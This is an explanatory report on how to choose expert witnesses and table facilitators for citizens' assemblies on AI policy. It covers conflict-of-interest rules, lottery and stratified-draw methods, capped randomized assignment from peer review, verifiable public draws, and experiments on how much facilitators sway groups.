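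Applicants must declare far more than this, including jobs, consultancies and advisory posts from the past five years, patents, relevant interests of close family members, and any shareholding worth more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's work. They must also declare any support such a company has given to their research institution, even if none of it went to them. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Commission staff decide whether it amounts to a conflict, and they can reject the applicant or impose restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings or votes. This gives the staff a good deal of power, because they must judge what an outsider might "reasonably" perceive as compromising.

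The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) does not bar company employees from the panel, but it requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so if appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. This stops any one company from dominating the panel, but in principle twenty companies could supply two members each. Companies may also help to fund the panel's work if their contributions are public.

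Aaronson and Moreno write that the experts on whom governments rely often work for the major suppliers of AI or have links to them, but they don't say how many. The UN's short biographies of the 40 members of one prominent panel allow a rough count. Five work for large companies that develop AI, namely Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Another six founded or run other businesses, including Alibaba Cloud and Multiverse Computing, though not all six businesses are clearly AI developers. So between an eighth and just over a quarter of the panel has a visible link to an AI developer. The proportion is probably higher if research grants and shareholdings are included, since the biographies generally don't cover them. Because the members are not a random sample of AI researchers, the count can't be generalised to the whole field.

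Some members have ties that are harder to classify. Leslie Teo leads work on SEA-LION, a language model from the Singaporean programme AI Singapore. AI Singapore is not a company, but like EPFL with Apertus, it has its own model to promote. Governments can also have interests. Ukraine, which abstained in the vote on the UN panel, raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

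### Why not exclude everyone with a stake?

The simplest rule would be to bar anyone with ties to a developer. Its main drawback is lost knowledge, a problem Guerrero (2021) analysed for jurors in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*. An "interested expert" knows much more than most people about some set of questions, but also has distinctive values or preferences about them that others may not share. One of Guerrero's examples is a biochemist who works for a developer of genetically modified crops and campaigns for rules that would permit them. Another is a lung specialist who came to advocate stricter tobacco regulation over a career treating cancer patients.

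Guerrero describes three ways people come to have both expert knowledge and a commitment to a cause. One experience can give someone both, as when a former prisoner becomes an expert on prisons and a campaigner for reform. Others care about a subject first and study it for that reason, or study it first and come to care because of what they learn. The knowledge and the commitment are connected in all three cases, so a compiler who excludes people for their commitment also loses their knowledge.

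There is still a case for excluding experts who have a stake in the outcome, because interests can affect how people filter evidence, what they believe before they see any, and how fully they tell the truth. Guerrero thinks the problem is worst when everyone with the relevant knowledge has an interest and all the interests point the same way. AI as a whole isn't like that, because it has many well-informed critics. But some questions come close, such as how a developer tests a model before release and what the tests cost, since most people with first-hand knowledge work for developers.

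Guerrero concentrates on people whose interests go beyond their own wealth or health and that of their family and friends. An AI engineer with valuable shares may also sincerely believe that the technology will cure diseases, and neither the engineer nor the compiler can easily tell which motive matters more. Campaigners have interests too, and applicants to the EU panel must declare any position they have held, paid or unpaid, in which they represented interests or defended an opinion in the field. A compiler who disqualified everyone who declared an interest would exclude the industry's critics as well as its employees.

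The argument for including people with a stake is stronger for expert witnesses than for the jurors Guerrero discusses. Unlike jurors, witnesses don't vote on the verdict or talk to the other jurors in private, and assembly members can ask them about their stake in front of everyone.

A made-up pool shows how much the definition matters. Suppose 80 specialists apply to brief an assembly on compulsory safety tests, and 60 of them have some tie to a developer. Twelve work for a developer or have a contract with one. Another 24 have had a personal tie in the past five years, such as a former job, a research grant or shares. The remaining 24 have received nothing themselves, but their departments have taken company money. Of all 80, 25 have tested an advanced AI model themselves, most of them while working for a developer.

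| Who is barred | Eligible | Eligible with a developer tie | Eligible with first-hand testing experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 60 | 25 |
| Current employees and contractors | 68 | 48 | 15 |
| Also anyone with a personal tie in the past five years | 44 | 24 | 4 |
| Also anyone whose department took company money | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The narrow definition, which resembles the EU's bar, leaves a pool where seven in ten people still have a tie. The broadest definition removes everyone with a tie, but also nearly all the experience. If the organiser then drew eight witnesses, the chance that none of them had tested an advanced model would be about 12 per cent under the narrow definition, 43 per cent with the five-year rule and 60 per cent under the broadest. Members might hear eight independent witnesses who could not tell them from experience whether the tests work.

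The Commission's option of appointing people with restrictions suggests a compromise. An organiser could let a developer's engineer answer factual questions about testing but not comment on the draft recommendations. It could also put everyone with a current or recent personal tie into a separate group and cap that group's places in a stratified draw. Members would then know which witnesses came from that group. This seems better than either extreme, although someone still has to set the cap.

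### Sorting the experts into sides

A compiler who wants a balanced pool must also decide what the sides are. Letting each side nominate experts reduces the need for a neutral judge of experts, and hardly anyone would be acceptable in that role to both developers and their critics. It also lets members hear the objections to a claim from someone who believes them, and outsiders can check the balance by counting the experts from each side. If the organisers in Belgium had reserved a fixed share of the places for critics from civil society, their panel would have included some.

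However, AI disputes rarely have just two sides. A large developer that already tests its models might welcome a legal duty that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Programmers who release models for anyone to download might oppose the same duty because they can't control what users do later. Some safety researchers would call the tests too weak, and some rights campaigners would say they measure the wrong harms. In the American consultation, which concerned openly available models, 81 of the 241 individuals who responded were anonymous, and Aaronson and Moreno found strong support for open-source AI among them. Such people are hard to class as either "industry" or "critics". An organiser could recognise five sides instead of two, but with eight places some sides would get two speakers and others one.

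Equal shares can also mislead members about matters of fact. Suppose nine in ten specialists think a certain test reliably detects a dangerous ability, and the rest disagree. A panel with four speakers on each side would make the question look unsettled. A random draw of eight from the whole field would contain at most one dissenter about four times in five. This would reflect specialist opinion more closely, though it may leave a sound objection unheard. The majority view is not always a safe guide either, since it may partly reflect who pays the specialists.

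A majority of computer scientists has no special authority on questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying with a patient, so giving opposing views equal time does much less harm there than on questions of fact. An organiser could reasonably choose experts on factual questions without regard to sides and balance only the pool of advocates.

The organisers in Germany planned something similar. In the first half of the process, members would hear only scientists who aimed to be neutral, and representatives of interest groups could speak later. Most topics would have two or three speakers with different emphases, and the organisers would ask the scientists to present opposing scientific positions as well as their own. Speck, for example, deliberately put the case against food labels. This lets members hear a minority view without giving its supporters half the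 speaking slots. But it depends on speakers being able to present a view they don't hold. The witnesses in the Scottish wind farm juries might have struggled to do this, because they thought poorly of their opponents' evidence.

The person who names the sides also has power over what the members can recommend. If the compiler defines the dispute as a choice between voluntary codes and a light legal duty, people from AI companies could fill both halves of the pool and it would still be balanced on paper. The choice of nominating bodies matters as much, because several groups may claim to speak for the critics but want quite different things. The Bundestag could rely on party groups whose sizes came from an election, but the camps in AI policy have no such measure of their support. An organiser could at least publish its proposed sides early and invite objections, as the Bundestag did with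 its pool.

### Publishing the list

If the pool is published, outsiders can count its members' ties to AI developers before the draw. The EU rules come closest, since the Commission must publish the names, CVs and declarations of interest of the people it appoints. But it uses technical measures to keep the declarations out of search results, so a reader has to know where to look. The UN resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

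Neither set of rules provides for publishing details of unsuccessful applicants, so an outsider can't tell whether critics of the industry didn't apply or were turned down. A compiler could fill this gap without naming anyone by publishing how many people with and without developer ties applied, and how many from each group passed every stage.

Publishing the eighty names lets a company offer some of those people consultancies before the draw. Members of the EU panel must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change. The compiler of a lottery pool could ask everyone in it for a new declaration just before the draw, and ask each person drawn for another.

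### Borrowing an existing panel

Compiling a pool can take almost a year. The Commission opened its call on 16 June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An organiser with only a few months might prefer to draw its witnesses from an existing panel.

The EU panel would supply 60 vetted people who do not currently work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. Most are academics, according to the European Commission, and the others work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. But the Commission chose all of them, so a lottery would only draw from people it had already selected. Because the panel has at most three nationals of any one country, a sample from it would be a poor guide to how opinion divides among AI specialists generally.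 Its members also advise the office that enforces the AI Act, which would make it awkward for them to tell citizens whether the Act is good.

Confidentiality could also be a problem. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. Its members would be well placed to brief an assembly on that subject, but their duty of professional secrecy might prevent them from sharing what they had learned.

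The Commission also has a reserve list, which would suit a lottery better. It holds the applicants who met the criteria but did not get a place, and they stay on it for the panel's term. Together with the 60 members, they make up everyone the Commission considers qualified, which is close to the database of experts Guerrero had in mind. The Commission fills vacancies from the reserve list by appointment, and the transparency rules cover only the experts it has appointed. An organiser would therefore need the Commission's help, and probably the applicants' consent, to draw from the list.

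The UN panel has a wider range of nationalities and fields, but it also includes the five company employees. A random draw of eight from its 40 members would include one of the five on average, and none of them about three times in ten. Merging the two panels would give an organiser 99 names, since only Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, sits on both. That would be enough for a lottery, but an assembly on AI in schools or workplaces would still need to find teachers and trade unionists elsewhere.

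## Drawing the names: what a lottery removes and what it leaves

Once the pool is public, somebody still has to choose a panel of eight from perhaps forty names. A lottery takes one decision away from the organiser, the choice among people who have all passed the same vetting.

### Keeping reasons out

The political theorist Oliver Dowlen (2009), in *Sorting Out Sortition*, argues that the essential feature of selection by lot, or sortition, is its "arationality". People reason about who may enter the pool and what to do with the result, but reasons for or against anyone play no part in the draw itself. Dowlen calls this step the "blind break".

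Peter Stone, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a selector's reasons might be. Any procedure that lets good reasons influence a choice also lets in bad ones. A lottery keeps out bad reasons only by keeping out all reasons, so it is worth using when excluding the bad ones matters more than losing the good ones. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone call this exclusion of reasons the "sanitizing effect" of a lottery in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*.

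The argument suits expert witnesses because outsiders have trouble telling the two kinds of reason apart. An organiser might pick a witness for speaking clearly or for being friendly to the sponsor, and the invitation would look the same. With a lottery, nobody needs to find out which reason it was. The organisers of the Belgian panel on AI, for example, changed their experts because members had become too critical, but they may sincerely have thought they were restoring balance.

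Good reasons still have a place in the vetting. Delannoi and colleagues point out that a process can exclude reasons at one stage and still be reasonable as a whole. They also separate "strong" uses of a lottery, which depend on the choice being made without reasons, from "weak" ones, such as rolling a die because it is quick. Dowlen and Stone disagree about whether drawing a representative sample is a strong or weak use. The disagreement matters little for a panel of eight, which is too small to represent a field. The case for drawing experts by lot therefore rests mainly on preventing interested parties from influencing the choice.

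Even then, the lottery protects only the selection itself. Delannoi and colleagues call random selection "corruption-proof" at that stage and treat later lobbying and bribery as a separate problem. They suggest that people chosen by lot start work immediately, with controls on who can approach them. Expert witnesses need time to prepare, so a company could still approach them between the draw and the hearing.

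The political scientist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, gives the most developed case for lotteries as a protection against capture. Bagg is writing about ordinary citizens with real powers of decision, and finds three advantages in choosing them at random:

- Powerful interests can't influence who gets the job.
- Ordinary people have no career in the field, so a firm can't tempt them with a future post.
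- They don't share the habits and blind spots of the political class.

The only advantage of a jury lottery that carries over to experts is that it stops a company from choosing its favourite researcher. It doesn't make experts as independent as jurors, because an AI researcher chosen by lot still has a career, may well hope to work for a developer one day, and has absorbed the assumptions of the profession.

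Bagg also warns that drawing the members by lot is not enough protection. Inexperienced citizens need preparation before they can judge complicated policy, and whoever prepares them has many opportunities to manipulate them. Regulators who depend on an industry for information often end up favouring it, and Bagg sees no reason to think that randomly selected citizens would be less susceptible. Bagg proposes giving citizens narrow questions, such as whether a particular official decision favoured a private interest, and letting openly partisan advocates on each side supply most of the information. Then nobody can hide an interest "behind a cloak of neutrality". An assembly on compulsory safety tests would suit this approach better than one on the values of AI systems. Bagg's argument is also a reason to tell members plainly which witnesses have ties to developers, however the organiser selects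 the witnesses.

Random selection sometimes picks the wrong person. According to Democratic Audit's *Heads or Tails*, Dowlen thinks that occasionally promoting an unworthy candidate is better than the deep social divisions that voting produces, but his judgement is about public office. On a panel of eight witnesses, one who cannot explain the subject wastes an eighth of the hearing, so how much harm a lottery does depends heavily on how good the vetting was.

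### How many tied experts a draw produces

Let *p* be the share of experts in the pool who have ties to a developer ("tied experts"), and *k* the number of places on the panel. In a simple draw everyone has the same chance, so the panel has *kp* tied experts on average. An organiser with a free choice could fill all *k* places with tied experts, if the pool has that many.

Suppose the pool has 40 experts, 10 of them tied, and the panel has eight places. A fair draw would select two tied experts on average. An organiser choosing by hand could invite eight tied experts, but a fair draw would produce such a panel only about once in 1.7 million attempts, because only 45 of the roughly 77 million possible panels consist entirely of tied experts.

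But the average conceals a good deal of variation. To find the chance of getting exactly *x* tied experts, multiply the number of ways to choose *x* people from the 10 by the number of ways to choose the other 8 − *x* from the remaining 30, then divide by the number of possible panels. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution:

P(*x*) = C(10, *x*) × C(30, 8 − *x*) / C(40, 8)

Here C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* people from *n*. The panel has exactly two experts with developer ties only 35 per cent of the time. It has none 7.6 per cent of the time and four or more 8.9 per cent of the time. So in about one assembly in six, either none of the experts or at least half of them would have developer ties.

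These accidents would cancel out over many assemblies, but not for an organiser who holds only one, or for the side that loses the draw. The formula *kp* also shows how much the result depends on the pool, since anyone who can add names to it can raise *p* without interfering with the draw.

### Simple draws, separate draws and strikes

Each of the main variants of the lottery allows some reasons to influence the selection again. The table applies the variants to the same pool of 40. For the strikes, it assumes that developers and their critics may each remove five names, and that the critics remove five experts with ties while the developers remove five people without ties.

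| Method | Tied experts on the panel, on average | Chance of four or more | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser chooses freely | Anything from 0 to 8 | Organiser decides | Organiser decides |
| Simple draw | 2 | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Stratified draw (2 places for tied experts, 6 for others) | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Five strikes for each side, then a simple draw | 1.3 | 1.1% | 18.5% |

A stratified draw removes the chance variation in how many tied experts are chosen. The organiser holds one lottery for two places among the 10 tied experts and another for six places among the other 30, so everyone still has a one-in-five chance, as in the simple draw. In Stone's terms, the organiser has let in a reason about groups but still excludes reasons about individuals.

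Somebody has to choose that reason, though. If the organiser gave tied experts four of the eight places, each of them would have a 40 per cent chance of being drawn and everyone else about 13 per cent. The draw would still be fair within each group, but the quota would have doubled the number of tied experts. The separate lotteries also control only what the organiser has classified. If the compiler counted people with company research grants as having no tie, the number of them drawn would still vary by chance.

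With so few places, an organiser can't stratify by much else. Three yes-or-no traits, such as having ties to an AI developer, having tested an advanced model and working outside a university, divide the pool into eight groups, leaving one place for each. Some groups might well be empty.

Reserving a place for essential knowledge can still be worthwhile. If only four of the 40 have tested an advanced AI model themselves, a simple draw would leave all of them out 39 per cent of the time. A separate lottery among the four for one place would prevent that.

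Trade treaties offer a working example of a stratified draw between opposing sides. The free trade agreement that the EU and South Korea signed in 2010 provides for a list of 15 arbitrators to settle disputes. Each side proposes five, and together they choose five nationals of neither side to act as chairs. When a dispute arises, the two sides try to agree on a panel of three. If they cannot agree within ten days, either side can ask for a draw, which takes one arbitrator from each side's names and the chair from the joint list.

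An AI assembly could copy the joint list. Developers and critics would each nominate some of the experts, and the rest would be people both sides accept. This third group would be especially useful on questions of fact, where two partisans might leave members with nothing but a disagreement. The treaty also uses the lottery as a fallback, so neither side gains by rejecting every name the other suggests. But governments that sign a treaty have already agreed who the parties are, which the camps in AI policy have not. A side that disliked the process could also refuse to nominate anyone.

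Strikes let each side's objections to particular people affect the draw. Lawyers in American jury trials have a similar right to remove some jurors without giving a reason. Strikes suit cases where one side distrusts a candidate but can't prove a conflict of interest. A side that has used its strikes will also find it harder to complain about the panel.

If both sides get the same number of strikes, the smaller group loses a larger share of its experts. In the example, five strikes each remove half of the tied experts but only a sixth of the others, so the tied share of the pool falls from 25 to 17 per cent. With ten strikes, the critics could remove every tied expert. Each side also has an incentive to strike the opponents who argue best, who may be the people members would learn most from. An organiser could limit these effects by allowing each side two or three strikes and then holding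 a stratified draw, which would fix the number of experts drawn from each group.

### Capping each person's chance

The draws described so far treat everyone in a group as equally suitable. But an organiser may want a specialist in model testing to speak about model testing, and a labour lawyer to speak about dismissals. Academic computer scientists have developed a lottery that takes such differences into account.

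Large AI conferences receive thousands of papers and use software to match them with reviewers. The software gives each reviewer a match score for each paper, based partly on the reviewer's past work and partly on their "bids" for the papers they would like to review. It then finds the assignment with the highest total score. Some reviewers have exploited this system by bidding for a friend's paper to praise it, or for a rival's to try to get it rejected.

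Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed a lottery with a cap on each reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper. Let S(*i*, *j*) be the match score of reviewer *i* for paper *j*, and F(*i*, *j*) the probability that the reviewer gets the paper. The software chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected total score,

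Σ S(*i*, *j*) × F(*i*, *j*), added up over all reviewers and papers,

under these conditions:

- The probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviewers it needs, such as three.
- The probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than the reviewer's maximum load, such as six papers.
- No F(*i*, *j*) exceeds a cap Q, such as 50 per cent. The conference can also set a different cap for each pair.

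The software must then use these probabilities to assign reviewers, while giving each paper the right number. Suppose reviewers Ana and Ben each have a 50 per cent chance of getting each of two papers, and each paper needs one of them. One coin toss decides whether Ana gets the first paper and Ben the second, or the other way round. The algorithm makes many such swaps around longer loops of reviewers and papers, weighting each toss to preserve each reviewer's original chance of getting each paper.

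The cap makes cheating much less likely to succeed. In a simulation based on data from ICLR 2018, an AI conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, Jecmen and colleagues let one dishonest reviewer bid for a target paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the reviewer with the eighth-best match for the paper never got it without bidding but always got it by bidding this way. With a 50 per cent cap, the same bidding worked at most half the time.

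The capped assignment lost a moderate amount of expertise, keeping 90.8 per cent of the best possible total match score. A later paper, *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), puts the method's loss at 5 to 15 per cent of assignment quality. The loss depends on how tight the cap is. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, tried a lottery of this kind in 2024 and kept 98 per cent of the usual match quality, as Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report. But the highest probability of assigning a reviewer to a given paper was 90 per cent, so a reviewer determined to get a certain paper might still have had an excellent chance.

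A match score only predicts how well someone will review a paper. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) therefore studied how reviewers rated their own expertise at two events that had assigned papers by capped lottery. One was a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, which capped the chance of any pairing at 50 per cent. The other was the 2022 AAAI conference, where the cap was 52 per cent and they studied the assignment of 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers. They estimated that assigning papers without a lottery would have raised reviewers' self-rated expertise only slightly, if at all.

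This suggests that the person who looks second-best from their record is often about as good as the best. But reviewers may misjudge their own expertise, and the researchers had to make assumptions about reviews that nobody wrote. The result may also hold less well for a mini-public, because a conference with thousands of reviewers usually has several good ones for each paper, whereas a pool of 40 may contain only one person who really understands how developers test their models.

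Lowering the cap on each expert's chance of being drawn can reduce the average suitability of the person chosen. Suppose five experts could speak on model testing, and the organiser rates their suitability at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Without a lottery, the organiser would choose the expert rated 10. A 50 per cent cap splits the chance equally between the top two, for an average rating of 9. A cap of one in three adds the third expert and lowers the average to 8. An equal draw among all five lowers it to 6. If the top three were rated 10, 9 and 9, the same caps would lower the average far less.

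Later researchers have tried to get more protection for the same loss of expertise. Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, noticed that a single cap can leave out randomness that would do no harm. If three reviewers suit three papers equally well, the software could give each reviewer a one-in-three chance of each paper without losing any expertise. With a cap of 50 per cent, it may instead give each paper only two possible reviewers. Their method gives less credit for each further increase in a reviewer's chance of getting a paper, which spreads the chances among similarly good candidates.

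For a mini-public, a cap's main weakness is that it limits individuals, not groups. In peer review, the typical threat is one person who wants to be assigned a particular paper, whereas a company that wants a friendly panel doesn't much mind which of its sympathisers gets on. In the pool of 40, with its 10 tied experts, suppose that nobody may have more than a 50 per cent chance of a place. An organiser who gave the tied experts the highest scores could still fill five of the eight places with them on average (10 times 50 per cent). Lowering the cap to 20 per cent would solve this, but it would also turn the process into a simple draw, since eight places among 40 people give each person a one-in-five chance.

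A capped draw therefore also needs a limit on groups. Jecmen and colleagues show how to keep two reviewers from the same group, such as an institution, off the same paper. When they randomly divided the ICLR reviewers into groups of 15 and allowed each paper at most one reviewer from any group, the total score didn't fall any further. An organiser could use the same method to avoid hearing two witnesses from one company.

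Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, use the sampling itself to try to avoid selecting similar people together. If two reviewers from the same region each have a 50 per cent chance of being assigned a paper, independent coin tosses would select both a quarter of the time. Their algorithm tries to raise one reviewer's probability as it lowers the other's, so that the paper gets exactly one of the two. Their method also discourages assigning past co-authors to the same paper, which would be useful in AI safety testing and other small fields where many specialists have worked together.

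The organiser of a mini-public with eight speaking slots doesn't need most of this procedure. They could define the topics, list three or four suitable experts for each, and hold a lottery for every slot. But scoring or shortlisting people for each topic would restore some of the discretion that the lottery was meant to remove. Written criteria and two independent scorers would help limit that discretion, as they would in the vetting.

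### When experts decline

A draw selects people to invite, but they can still decline. If tied experts accept more readily than the others, they will make up a larger share of the panel than of the pool.

Suppose again that a quarter of the pool is tied. Tied experts accept 80 per cent of invitations, perhaps because their employers pay for their time, and the others accept 40 per cent. Out of every 100 invitations, 25 go to tied experts and 20 of them accept. The other 75 produce 30 acceptances. So tied experts fill 20 of every 50 places, or 40 per cent. More generally, if tied experts accept at rate *a* and the others at rate *b*, the tied share of the panel is

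*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In the pool of 40, this would leave eight tied experts and 12 others willing to come. A panel of eight would have 3.2 tied experts on average instead of two. The chance of four or more would rise from 8.9 per cent to about 39 per cent, even though nobody had interfered with the draw.

The more people decline, the less the draw affects who ends up on the panel. In the Scottish wind farm juries, organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses. At that rate, only about 11 of the 40 experts would be willing to come, and eight of them would get places. The draw would exclude only about three willing people, so the panel would mostly reflect who was free on a Saturday and had someone to pay for their time.

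How the organiser replaces people who decline matters just as much. If an organiser draws eight names, four decline, and the organiser hand-picks the substitutes, the lottery has chosen only half the panel. At the Scottish rate, it would have chosen about two of the eight. An organiser who wanted more control could encourage refusals by offering an unwelcome expert an awkward date or only a day to reply.

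A fixed replacement order closes this gap. The organiser draws all 40 names in sequence before inviting anyone. The first eight get invitations, and when someone declines, the next person on the list gets one. Everyone invited should receive the same letter, fee and deadline. The organiser should also publish how many people declined and where they stood in the order.

If the organiser draws replacements from a single list, the group that accepts more often will still tend to be overrepresented. With a stratified draw, the organiser keeps a separate ordered list for each group, so another expert without a tie replaces one who declines. This keeps the panel at two tied experts and six others, provided each list is long enough. If 40 per cent of the 30 experts without ties would accept, about 12 are available for the six places. If each instead had a 28 per cent chance of accepting, as in the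 Scottish case, the list would run out before filling all six places about 12 per cent of the time. The organiser should decide beforehand whether to leave such places empty, since filling them from the other group would break the quota.

Money would help too. If a fee and help with childcare raised acceptance among experts without ties from 40 to 60 per cent, the share of experts with ties on a panel chosen by simple draw would fall from 40 to 31 per cent. The organiser could also ask candidates to confirm the dates before they enter the pool. This wouldn't make busy people available, but outsiders would see that eight of the 20 willing experts had ties, and could object or ask for more names before the draw.

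Making service compulsory, as with jury duty, is not realistic for experts, because an unwilling expert witness could give a poor talk. Yoram Gat, writing about assemblies of ordinary citizens, notes that usually fewer than 10 per cent of those invited accept, but still thinks that a body made up mostly of people forced to serve would be "a recipe for disaster".

### Letting outsiders check the draw

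A lottery protects against suspicion only if people can see that the organiser ran it honestly. Gat complains that organisers of assemblies have usually drawn the members out of public sight, and have sometimes left the draw to a private contractor whom the public has to trust. Such a contractor could also handpick eight convenient experts and claim to have drawn them by lot.

In *Criteria for the acceptability of an allotment procedure*, a post on a blog about selection by lot, Gat lists the requirements for a checkable draw. Before the draw, the organiser must publish the number of places, the full pool, the method for generating a string of random digits, and the rule that turns those digits into a list of names. The rule must give everyone practically the same chance. The organiser must then generate the digits in public, exactly once, with the result immediately visible to everyone.

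The digits serve as a public random seed, so they should come from something the organiser can't control or predict. One commenter on the post suggested combining a barometer reading with digits from a stock market index, but Gat thought both would be hard to verify and open to manipulation. The numbers from a national lottery on an agreed future date seem a better choice, since another organisation draws them in front of a large audience. The lottery also offers some of the showmanship the commenter wanted, which matters because the public has to believe that nobody could have rigged the draw.

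In a simple version, the organiser could number the experts from 1 to 40 and name next Saturday's lottery as the source of the seed. After the lottery, the organiser joins each expert's number to the winning numbers and runs the result through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a long number that looks random. Sorting the experts by their long numbers gives the whole order, including the replacements. Anyone with the published list can repeat the calculation on a laptop and should get the same order. For a stratified draw, the organiser would sort each group separately.

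The seed has to be long enough for every possible panel to be drawn. A four-digit number has only 10,000 possible values, so it could produce at most 10,000 of the 77 million possible panels. An organiser could make a longer seed by combining the results of two or three lottery draws.

Gat's requirement to run the draw exactly once is easy to overlook. For the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the organisers tried four settings of their algorithm and sampled three assignments from each. The programme committee then chose one after looking at statistics on the results. That was a sensible way to introduce a new system for matching thousands of papers, but in a mini-public it would return the choice to the organiser. With 12 simple draws from the pool of 40, there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one panel has four or more tied experts, and about a 61 per cent chance that at least one has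 none. An organiser who could pick among the 12 would often be able to choose either kind of panel, and could still truthfully say that it came from a lottery.

An organiser can have honest reasons to reject a draw, for example if nobody on the panel has ever tested a model. An organiser who foresees this should reserve a place beforehand for someone who has. If the organiser still wants the right to draw again, the published rules should state exactly which results would trigger a new draw and which later lottery would supply the new seed.

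## Assigning facilitators by lot

The lotteries described so far choose the people who address the whole assembly. Members also spend hours in small-table discussions, where a facilitator can influence their conclusions.

### What a facilitator controls

At a small table, the facilitator decides who speaks next and for how long. The facilitator often takes the notes too, and remarks left out of them are unlikely to reach the other tables. The facilitator also judges when the group has finished with a question, and may suggest wording once members are close to agreement. In an assembly on compulsory safety tests, a facilitator could change "developers must test their models" to "developers should be encouraged to test their models" while tidying up the sentence.

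Facilitators need some of this power to stop the most vocal members from dominating, as Spada and Vreeland (2013) point out in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*. But one of the two researchers watched facilitators on the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and even threaten people to get the result they wanted. Such bullying is unlikely in a professionally run assembly, though the moderator who cut off a member of the Belgian panel on AI was using the same power to interrupt.

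### Experiments on facilitators' influence

Spada and Vreeland tested what happens when a facilitator takes sides. In autumn 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale University met in 24 small groups to discuss how the course should assess them, and then held a binding vote. They didn't know they were in an experiment. Each group had one of 12 facilitators, who was randomly assigned to read out either a neutral script or one that favoured a particular option. Each script had three statements, spread over a 15-minute discussion. Partisan facilitators could also nod or shake their heads, but could do nothing else to persuade the students.

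With a neutral facilitator, 17 per cent of students voted to write one short paper and one long one, and the rest preferred three short papers. A facilitator who argued for the option with the long paper raised its share of the vote by about 20 percentage points. In a later discussion about exams, 94 per cent supported the popular option, and a facilitator who backed the unpopular one cut that support by about 20 points. Arguing for an option that most students already liked had smaller and less certain effects.

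Members of a citizens' assembly might be harder to sway than students in a 15-minute discussion, because they hear from many more people over several days. But a biased facilitator would also have far longer to influence them.

Spada and Vreeland found that the facilitators' script changed votes. They detected no differences between the effects of individual facilitators, probably because all of them followed scripts. A company that could write the instructions for every table would therefore have little need to choose the facilitators.

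Without a common script, the choice of facilitator can affect results a good deal. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of Africa. The facilitators were drawn at random from a group of civil society leaders and public officials, and some led more than one discussion. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between facilitators accounted for more than a third of the variation in results, and opinions moved towards the facilitators' own. The researchers recorded the facilitators' preferences a week after the event, so some facilitators may have picked up views from their groups. Still, the study is a close precedent for drawing facilitators from a pool, and it suggests that the draw determines which facilitator influences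 each group without reducing that influence.

An experiment in Tanzania found no such influence (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020, *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*). In April 2015, about 370 people from a national sample spent two days discussing what to do with the country's newly discovered natural gas. The researchers randomly divided them into 25 groups of about 15, each with a facilitator, and formed new groups halfway through. They told the facilitators to encourage people to speak and never to give an opinion. The groups did not vote or try to agree, and members gave their final answers individually by phone.

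A one-point difference in a facilitator's initial view on the study's scale was associated with a difference of only 0.02 points in members' later views, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.05. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, is associated with the format and so had an interest in the result, but the estimate is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Farrar and colleagues (2009), whom Spada and Vreeland cite, compared groups with active and passive facilitators, none of whom expressed an opinion, and also found no robust difference in members' policy views.

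Facilitators who argue for a position can clearly move votes, but those who keep their views to themselves may have little effect on what people later say in private. Citizens' assemblies fall between these two cases, because facilitators are supposed to be neutral but participants at each table often draft recommendations together. The groups at Yale and in Tanzania did not have to draft anything, so neither experiment tested a facilitator's influence over wording.

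### Drawing facilitators and assigning tables

An organiser could draw facilitators by lot from a wide pool, such as 30 vetted people from several firms and universities. Alternatively, the organiser could hire a team in the usual way and use a lottery only to assign its members to starting tables. The facilitators can then rotate. With six facilitators and six tables, for example, each facilitator moves one table along after each session and has worked with every table after six sessions.

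The two lotteries protect against different kinds of bias. Suppose an assembly has 60 members in six groups of 10, and a biased facilitator changes two votes in a group, roughly the effect at Yale. The table compares a team with one biased facilitator to a team whose firm has briefed all six facilitators to favour developers. For the wide pool, it assumes that the firm's six facilitators are among the 30 candidates, the other 24 are neutral, and nobody rotates.

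| How facilitators get their tables | Votes changed if one of the firm's six is biased | Votes changed if all six are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser assigns the firm's team | 2, at a table the organiser chooses | 12 |
| Lottery assigns the firm's team | 2, at a random table | 12 |
| Lottery assigns the firm's team, which then rotates | 2 to 12, spread over all tables | 12 |
| Lottery draws six people from the wide pool | 0.4 on average | 2.4 on average |

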